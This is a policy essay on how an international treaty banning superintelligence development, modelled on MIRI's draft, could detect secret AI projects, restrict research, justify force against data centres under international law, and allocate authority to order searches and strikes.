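When instruments can't detect a project, inspectors depend on people who know about it. Article X forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels any contract that would stop them from reporting a violation, and offers them and their families asylum. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect secret projects. One model for rewarding informants is a US financial regulator's programme that gives them 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI team is less sure about rewards, which a government might see as paying its citizens to betray their country.

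The chance of a leak rises quickly with the size of the staff. Suppose each employee has a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 92% with 500 employees (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), but less than 10% with 20.

Members would also use their own satellites, intercepts and spies, and would promise not to interfere with one another's. This intelligence would be especially important in countries outside the agreement, where inspectors would have no right of entry. An intelligence agency might notice that a group of well-known researchers had stopped publishing and moved to the same town, or that a shell company was renting chips. Scher expects AI research to be harder to spot than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much physical presence.

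If the evidence pointed to a particular building, a member could request a challenge inspection. Once the United States and China had both agreed, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles as they left. Operators could delete a lot of data in a day, but they would struggle to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. The draft allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, so inspectors could not use them to search thousands of buildings at random.

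The MIRI team modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives members a similar right. Scher notes that no member has ever used it. Governments may fear that an inspection will find nothing and embarrass them, or that the other side will demand one in return. They might be more willing to ask for an inspection if they thought a hidden data centre could kill everyone, but they would be reluctant to reveal how they had found it.

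### Two programmes that stayed hidden

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made real medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments grasped the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

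Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme. If it employed an average of 20,000 people over fifteen years, they had done about 300,000 person-years of work before a senior insider gave the West a detailed account. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 employees would have about a 0.2% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 92% in the earlier example. The chance would be higher in a country whose citizens can travel and speak freely. AI researchers who believed their project might kill their own families would also have a motive to expose it that few Soviet scientists had. But in a closed state, whistleblowing could fail almost completely.

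Iraq's nuclear programme escaped detection even though Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its declared nuclear material about twice a year. The inspectors accounted for that material correctly, but they had no practical way to look for undeclared work, some of it in other buildings at the research centre they inspected.

When the American-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list included two nuclear sites, according to the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force. By the end of the war, the list included eight. UN inspectors later found more than twenty, so the coalition had started the war knowing of fewer than a tenth of them, despite having the best satellites in the world and a strong reason to look.

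One reason for the failure was that Iraq enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, while analysts were looking for more modern equipment. Information from a defector helped inspectors find Iraq's equipment in 1991. AI inspectors could make a similar mistake if they looked only for large collections of the latest chips while a project used an unfamiliar method that needed far fewer.

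In response, the IAEA adopted a stronger model agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors look for undeclared activities, and the MIRI team cites it as a precedent. Intelligence agencies then made the opposite mistake. In 2002 American and British officials claimed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, but inspectors found none after the invasion. A system sensitive enough to catch most secret AI projects would also produce many false alarms, particularly if it relied on signs as ambiguous as air conditioning.

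Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination if they fail independently. Four such methods that each found 36% of secret projects would together find about 83%. A company hiding from its own government might face odds like these, because it doesn't control the electricity supplier, the chip distributor, the tax office or its employees' passports. A government controls all of them, so it can defeat several methods at once. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of finding a large private project in a cooperative country, but a much worse chance of finding a project that a capable state wanted to hide.

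### A limit that keeps falling

Even these odds hold only if the computation needed for a dangerous system stays the same. It has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to 16/3ᵗ after *t* years to give the same assurance. The largest cluster they could leave unmonitored would have about 0.6 of an H100's capacity after three years and about 0.2 after four. By then, a machine that small could produce a system as capable as 16 H100s could have produced in the same time when the agreement began.

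That is within the range of an ordinary computer. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer machines, so each of those machines has 0.1 to 0.33 of an H100's capacity. If the limit fell to a third of its level each year, it would reach the top of that range after about three and a half years and the bottom after a little over four and a half.

Newer estimates are less reassuring. Barnett cites studies that put the yearly fall between threefold and sixtyfold. Restrictions on research would presumably slow the fall, and Rahman assumes a yearly improvement of 50% under the MIRI treaty. The table shows how far the limit would have to drop in each case.

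| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Limit after 1 year (H100-equivalents) | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.3 | 0.004 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |

At the highest rate, the limit would fall to the level of a good home computer in less than a year. The limit on training runs would also have to fall. If it fell threefold each year, the ban would start at 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. The draft requires no monitoring below that level.

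The calculation may exaggerate how quickly home computers become dangerous. Scher cites evidence that the benefits of some of the most important innovations depend on the size of the training run, so a gain measured on a huge cluster may be smaller on one machine. A small computer could also be limited by its memory before it was limited by its speed. But even if these effects doubled the time available, home computers would still become dangerous within the first ten years of a treaty meant to last for decades.

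This is why the MIRI team wants to restrict research as well as chips, though they acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden drops in the computation AI needs as well as the steady fall. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by about a factor of seven on its own, or roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that controls on chips would hardly affect it. Inspectors might not have time to adjust to a breakthrough, as they would with steady progress.

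### Policing ideas

Article VIII would restrict research into general-purpose AI, better chips and training across scattered sites. The international technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. The proposal's main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

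This research would be harder to detect than a large training run. An earlier study by Barnett, which Scher summarises, examined the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, which is half the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

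Inspectors would therefore have to keep track of researchers. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, with someone from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. They could also monitor where those people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. How practical this is depends on how many people they would have to track. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of the field.

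Interviews would work best with people who had something to lose and weren't good at lying. Scher suggests polygraphs as an extra check but concedes that scientists have not established their reliability. Scher's catalogue of 28 methods includes familiar ones, such as search warrants and sting operations, as well as newer ones, such as putting monitoring software on researchers' computers and using AI to review their code. Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use some of these methods for political repression.

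The law might prevent more of this research than inspections would. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. The estimate is speculative, but the reasoning is sound. Research that nobody can publish, teach or fund openly would lose most of the people who now do it for a salary or a reputation. A few determined groups would remain, along with any government laboratory that considered itself exempt.

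The greatest weakness of this layer is that AI systems increasingly do the research themselves. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any people, so there would be few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers. The model could work on new algorithms around the clock in a building too small for a satellite to pick out. Governments would have fewer qualms about monitoring AI systems than about monitoring scientists, but they would first have to find the computers running them.

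### Watching everyone

If research restrictions failed, governments that still wanted to prevent ASI would have to monitor ordinary computers. The MIRI team doubts this is possible and thinks it would be wrong in any case. Monitoring might involve registering every powerful graphics card, including those bought for gaming, and installing software that reported each machine's computations to the authorities. Technically skilled owners could remove the software, so the authorities might also need to search homes.

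People who own such machines can also pool them over the internet. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, combined 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, according to Kryś and colleagues (2025) in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They caution that training an AI system is a very different task, so the comparison shows only how much hardware private individuals own.

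The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme form of this approach in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what a society would have to do if a technology made it easy for almost anyone to cause mass destruction. One possibility was a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

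In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an official decides whether to speak to the wearer through the tag, send a police unit or take no action. Removing the tag also attracts attention.

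Bostrom calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global economic output. For today's population of more than eight billion, that would be nearly $1.2 trillion a year. He thought the system might pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of today's cost, but cameras, data storage and AI analysis have all become cheaper since he wrote.

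Bostrom presented this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that such a system could help a tyrant. A camera can recognise someone mixing chemicals in a kitchen, but a person training a prohibited AI model looks much like anyone else using a computer. The authorities would also need to read what was on the screen and check what the computer was doing when nobody was using it. Governments would have to make their own scientists wear the tags too, because exempting them would leave the projects that are already hardest to find as well hidden as before.

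## When force could be used against an AI project

Suppose an intelligence agency finds a secret training run in a country whose government refuses to stop it. Outsiders can't arrest the people involved, but another state might hack the computers, seize the chips or bomb the building. A state that bombs a data centre acts on suspicion, often on evidence it won't publish, and may kill everyone working there. Nobody can reverse the attack if the computers turn out to have been doing harmless work such as weather forecasting. A court, by contrast, convicts a named person of something already done, on evidence the defence has tested, and an appeal can correct its mistakes.

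### What Article XII allows

Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, any member may take a protective action if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build or deploy ASI in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. The target can be a state or a private group, inside or outside the agreement. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The draft doesn't define credible evidence, so the attacking state would be the first to judge whether its evidence qualifies.

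The evidence could also concern a fairly modest run. The draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is dangerous, so the engineer's would count. A member would still have to argue that an attack was necessary and proportionate. But the engineer might face only a fine in her own country while a foreign air force regarded her building as a target.

Before attacking, a member should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military force. It could skip the early steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", and most AI cases could be described that way. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about twelve days, and sanctions rarely change a government's mind that quickly.

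The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This requirement is weaker than the laws of war, which forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, whatever the mission requires. Even the stricter rule might restrain an attacker very little here, because a commander who believed the attack was preventing human extinction would consider hardly any number of deaths excessive.

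The limits on the attacker's aims are clearer. The attacker may not use the threat of ASI as a pretext for seizing territory or resources or for overthrowing a government. It must publish a statement of its purpose, its target and its conditions for stopping. The statement can wait until "security permits", so an attacker that uses covert sabotage might never have to publish one. The action must end once the target verifiably gives up or destroys the chips, the attacker itself decides that the threat is over, or the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped.

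The Executive Council reviews every protective action, but nothing in the text requires its approval beforehand. The Council judges whether an action "was not necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted", and MIRI's summary also uses the past tense, which suggests that the review comes after the action. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the attacker give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions against the attacker. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

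Scher and colleagues at MIRI hope that states will wait for a ruling before they attack. A member accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Most arms agreements leave the threat of force unstated, but the team wrote it into theirs because they consider it central to deterrence and because a written rule can include safeguards against misuse.

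### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. A cyberattack that wrecked machinery would probably count as force, but visa bans and most sanctions would not. The Charter makes exceptions for self-defence and for action authorised by the Security Council. Article XII relies on self-defence, and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require a state to strike first.

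The Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments take these words literally. Others, including the United States and the United Kingdom, think a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test dates from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and burned an American steamer that was supplying rebels. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general accepted that states may act against imminent attacks, but said they should take more distant threats to the Security Council.

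Some government lawyers now interpret imminence more loosely, considering how terrible the attack would be and whether this is the last chance to prevent it. If the advocates are right about the danger, both factors would favor using force against an ASI project. But even the looser test requires an attack, and a company trying to build a helpful superintelligence isn't attacking anyone, even if it is about to kill everyone by accident. International law also lets states plead necessity when they break a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril, but that plea doesn't excuse aggression.

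After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Israel argued that this had been its last chance, because the reactor would soon be running and bombing it later would spread radiation over Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. An attack on an AI project would face the same objection. Bombing another state's territory can also amount to the crime of aggression if the breach of the Charter is serious and obvious enough. Under present law, a leader who orders such a strike may therefore be closer to committing an international crime than a developer building superintelligence.

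Security Council authorisation would remove most of these difficulties. The Council can order or permit force against any "threat to the peace", even if no one has attacked. In 1990 it authorised the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The MIRI team cites this power as a precedent for protective actions, but the Charter gives it to the Council, whereas Article XII would let one state act alone. The veto would also protect the five permanent members' projects and probably those of their close allies.

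Governments can invite foreign forces in, as Iraq did in 2014 to fight Islamic State. It is much less clear whether a state can consent to an attack in advance, by treaty, if its government objects when the attack comes. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but the Union has never used it. A 1960 treaty allowed Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom to "take action" to preserve the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on it when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers, and Turkish troops are still there.

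If an AI treaty copied the African clause, a member that attacked another under the agreed conditions would have a respectable legal defence. Under Article XII, members only promise not to treat a measured protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. They don't expressly consent to being attacked. An accused member could argue that it had withdrawn any consent it gave, and that the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

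None of this works against a state that never joined, because a treaty can't impose obligations on a country that hasn't agreed to them. Members could promise one another to tolerate an attack on an outsider, but that promise wouldn't change whether the attack was lawful. Article XV says that a country remains subject to protective actions after it withdraws, and requires it to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Because a former member once agreed to those terms, the others have a slightly better argument for acting against it than against a state that never joined.

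### From a rogue data centre to mutual sabotage

The best-known call for this kind of force came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a 2023 *TIME* article. He proposed an international moratorium whose signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts. He expected superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, while even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so he thought governments should accept some risk of war to stop large training runs. MIRI adds that this argument assumes governments can see dangerous progress in time and that an attack would prevent superintelligence.

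*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar threat without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power can't tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of the system or use it to dominate everyone else. Each power would therefore sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and the threat of sabotage would deter both from starting them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

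The first step would be spying. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil a training run, for example by corrupting its data, and later attacks might openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, although the three doubt that anyone would need them. The most severe step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the arrangement stable, the three want governments to tell each other what these steps are, allow inspections, and build large data centres far from cities. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long.

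Critics doubt that a government would know when to attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack, while AI has nothing so obvious. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI thinks that is dangerously late, and that a foreign spy would find it hard to distinguish such research from ordinary automated programming. A state could also approach the threshold so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Inspections would help, but MIRI thinks a rival would accept them only under a credible threat, and the threat isn't credible until someone can see what the rival is doing.

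Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to AI systems one task at a time, which would be harder to notice.

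Another objection is that there are too many targets. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hacking might not be much more effective. A developer can restore a sabotaged run from an earlier saved copy, and can switch off the power before an attack spreads to every machine. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In war games that the MIRI analyst had seen, sabotage slowed both sides' AI programmes but never halted either.

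Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects still need enormous data centres and a fragile supply chain, which a powerful state could block for months or years. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on defence and its refusal to negotiate will reveal its intentions. This is reasonable if the aim is to buy a few years for diplomacy, which is all they ask of MAIM, but a ban meant to last decades would need something more permanent.

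Better defences could also make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects.

The threat itself might start a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, expected each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that whoever reached superintelligence first might be able to block the other's attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and exist with or without MAIM. They also reject the charge of coercion, arguing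 that a bid for total dominance can itself be an act of war and that sabotage is self-defence. International law doesn't support them on this point so far. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using it would be.

Mazarr proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and protect their own by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making AI systems harder to knock out. This approach may well be safer than a standing threat of attack. But inspectors could hardly enforce a ban in countries that had hidden and dispersed their chips, so governments would have to choose between this approach and an enforceable ban.

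Article XII resolves the objection about triggers, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP or 16 H100s is far more precise than "fully automated research" and applies much earlier. MIRI recommended this kind of change in its critique of MAIM, seven months before it published the draft. However, a clear limit does not reduce the number of targets or the danger of retaliation.

### What bombing nuclear sites achieved

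No one is known to have attacked a data centre to stop superintelligence, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. That evidence is limited because there have been few attacks, and nobody can know how the programmes would have developed without them.

The Osirak raid destroyed its target in a couple of minutes. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it had mixed effects. Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium and had to take a slower, more difficult route to a bomb. But Iraq's leaders had not yet committed to a full weapons programme, and the attack prompted them to start one in secret. It took the Gulf War to end that programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991, when Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

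Syria, by contrast, never replaced the reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007. It had been building the reactor secretly in the desert with North Korean help, and it cleared the ruins after the strike. Most of the programme was in that one building, and Syria probably couldn't have rebuilt it alone.

Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared a larger set of attacks in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). Some attacks delayed a nuclear programme and others did not, depending largely on whether the attacker knew where the important facilities were. In earlier statistical work, they found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, when they had recently fought the target or when the target was highly autocratic. This suggests that governments would use Article XII mainly against their enemies, and might only protest if an ally ran an equally dangerous project.

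Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. It was the largest attack on a nuclear programme so far. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years.

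The strikes also left the IAEA knowing less than before. Iran has not let the agency's inspectors into the bombed sites since, or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the quarter before November 2026, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at an undamaged power station. The agency had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later, it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

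The strikes didn't satisfy the attackers either. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again over its alleged nuclear programme, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, as believing Iran's enriched uranium is still at the nuclear sites. If he is right, the material most useful for a weapon is still in Iran after two bombing campaigns.

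Iraq had also shut inspectors out after an attack. They left just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in December 1998, and did not return for almost four years. Scher and colleagues cite both the 1998 campaign and the 2025 strikes as precedents for protective actions. They show that states will act, but suggest that an attack can leave the coalition without the inspectors on whom the rest of the agreement depends.

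A very large AI cluster is like the Syrian reactor in that it is a single expensive site, which the owner couldn't easily replace if the coalition controlled the supply of chips. The finished model is more like Iran's uranium but even harder to destroy, since someone can copy the weights to another building before an attack. The researchers would also keep their knowledge. An attack would therefore be most effective early in a training run, when the evidence against the project is likely to be weakest.

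### The drone strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the new war began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud company, AWS. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, according to Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran said it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure.

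The strikes caused structural damage and cut power. Two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region went offline. Kahn (2026) reports disruption to banking and payments. Amazon said it expected recovery to take a long time because of the physical damage, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

So a middling military power with drones can disable a large, undefended data centre, as Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed. But Iran could easily reach these sites, and it was not trying to halt a training run. A developer with saved copies of its model might have moved the work to another region, as many AWS customers could move theirs.

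The disruption to banks shows how difficult it would be to spare civilians. A cloud data centre may train a model in one hall while it processes wages or hospital records in the next. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes a rule that members should avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, since keeping them apart would make an attack less harmful. But the rule would bind only members, and a government that feared an attack might deliberately put its AI chips beside a hospital's servers.

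### Weak states and nuclear-armed ones

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed their nuclear sites. Governments have been much more careful with countries that could hit back hard. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 1994 American officials drew up plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. After North Korea tested a weapon in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions.

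A rough calculation shows why the same evidence could justify an attack on one country and not on another. Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and bombing it has a 20% chance of preventing that. Bombing cuts the risk of extinction by two percentage points, an expected saving of 2% of everyone alive. If the target is a nuclear-armed state and the attack has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills half of humanity, the expected loss is 2.5% of everyone alive, more than the expected saving. If the target has no nuclear weapons and the chance of such a war is only 0.1%, the expected loss falls to 0.05%, and bombing looks worthwhile.

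These numbers are invented, and they count only people alive today. Someone who gives great weight to future generations, or who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction, would attack in both cases. But a president would have to decide with Chinese or American missiles aimed at their own country, probably using intelligence that some advisers doubted.

The two countries most able to build ASI, the United States and China, are also the most dangerous to attack. If both wanted the ban, they could credibly threaten almost any other country, and would probably seldom need to use force. If one of them cheated, the other would have to bomb a nuclear power and trust it to keep its promise not to retaliate, just after catching it breaking the agreement. Smaller countries would see that nuclear powers were harder to punish, so a government that expected to be a target would have one more reason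 to want nuclear weapons of its own.

The MIRI team suggests some less violent options for the two leading powers. Each could install kill switches in the other's declared clusters to shut them down permanently, or every new chip could be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing its licence. Either method would be far safer than an airstrike on a nuclear-armed state. But undeclared clusters would have no kill switches, and chips made before the system began would work without a licence.

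## Who would authorise searches and strikes

Before anyone searches a building, switches off its chips or bombs it, someone has to decide that the evidence is good enough. Within a country, a detective usually asks a judge for a warrant, and both work under the same legal system, but governments share no such system. The designers of an AI treaty must therefore choose who may order a search, who sees the results, who may order the use of force, who can block these decisions and who reviews them afterwards.

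Suppose customs records and a former employee's statement suggest that an undeclared building holds 1,000 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. The building might be in a small country that never joined the treaty, or it might be in Nevada or the Chinese province of Guizhou. The choice of who authorises a search or strike matters most if the building is in Nevada or Guizhou.

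### Two governments in charge

The MIRI draft gives nearly all authority to an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council approves challenge inspections, sets policy and appoints the Director-General, who runs a staff of inspectors and specialists called the Coalition Technical Body. Both governments must agree to each decision, and if they don't, nothing changes. They also fund the organisation's regular budget.

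Scher and colleagues explain that decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", because no AI agreement could work without the two leading countries. They also think a small council can adapt the rules faster than a large one. Other powerful states, or states with leverage over part of the AI supply chain, might later negotiate a place on the council, but MIRI writes in its summary that it may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the same two countries. The team compares the council to the IAEA's board, but the resemblance is slight because that board has 35 members and usually decides by majority.

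The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General, acting alone, can immediately change the limits on training runs and chip clusters or widen the range of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, which seem to include an order to pause a suspicious training run in that member's own country.

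The MIRI team counts the consensus rule as a strength because neither power could relax the limits alone. But the rule would also let either power block tighter limits. Algorithms are improving threefold a year, so a year of deadlock would have the same effect as tripling every limit.

A member unhappy with another's explanation can take the dispute to the same council. The council may share what it knows, hold closed technical sessions or have the technical body gather more evidence, and then decides whether there was a violation. MIRI's summary calls the council a possible "neutral arbitrator". That is plausible in a dispute between Brazil and Nigeria, but if China accuses the United States, the council consists of the accuser and the accused, and the draft requires neither to abstain.

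The technical body must also give Washington and Beijing all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered. Other members have no right to the same access.

Force is the exception to joint control. A search needs the consent of two governments, but any member may attack on its own evidence, for example with an airstrike, and face the council's review later. The draft makes force a last resort, but a government whose request for a search had failed could argue that it had no other option.

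### Fifteen members and no veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has much of the same text but spreads the power more widely. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on its council, and a conference of all the treaty's members, in which each has one vote, elects ten other members for two-year terms. Eight votes are enough to approve a search. All members contribute to the budget on a scale based on the UN's.

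To see how the voting rule affects which searches are approved, suppose each council member, voting independently, has a 90% chance of supporting a justified search and a 30% chance of supporting an unjustified one.

| Voting rule | Justified searches approved | Unjustified searches approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two members, unanimous | 81% | 9% |
| Fifteen members, unanimous | 21% | almost none |
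| Fifteen members, majority | almost all | 5% |

On these assumptions, a majority vote of fifteen members does better on both counts than a unanimous vote of two, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But real votes aren't independent. Allies vote together, and a suspected government will vote against a search of its own territory, so the advantage would be smaller in practice. It would disappear if the United States and China refused to join a body that could outvote them.

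### The Security Council

Miotti's 2023 proposal for a compute-cap treaty would send reports of suspected projects to the UN Security Council, which already has most of the powers an AI agency would want. The Council can order inspections and sanctions or authorise war if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes the decision. Its orders would bind even states outside an AI treaty. It can also act quickly. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's 2006 nuclear test.

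A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on compulsory measures. The United States or China could therefore lawfully veto a compulsory search of its own data centre. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, which embarrasses the vetoing country but doesn't overturn the veto.

Permanent members of the UN Security Council use their vetoes to protect allies as well as themselves. In 2017, investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed Syria's government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed three attempts that autumn to extend the investigators' mandate, and their work ended.

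Powerful members may also use inspections to spy. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up an inspectorate, UNSCOM, with the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In 1999, American officials admitted that their intelligence services had used its inspections as cover for spying on the Iraqi government. AI inspectors would enter buildings containing commercial and military secrets, so their hosts would have good reason to fear the same.

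### Inspectors who can't use force

No country has a veto on the IAEA's board. The outgoing board gives 13 of the 35 seats to countries with advanced nuclear industries, and the agency's member states elect the other 22. The system's weakness is its dependence on the suspected state to let inspectors in. In February 1993 the agency showed the board American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board demanded access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China voting against. China had a veto in the Security Council, which only urged North Korea to reconsider.

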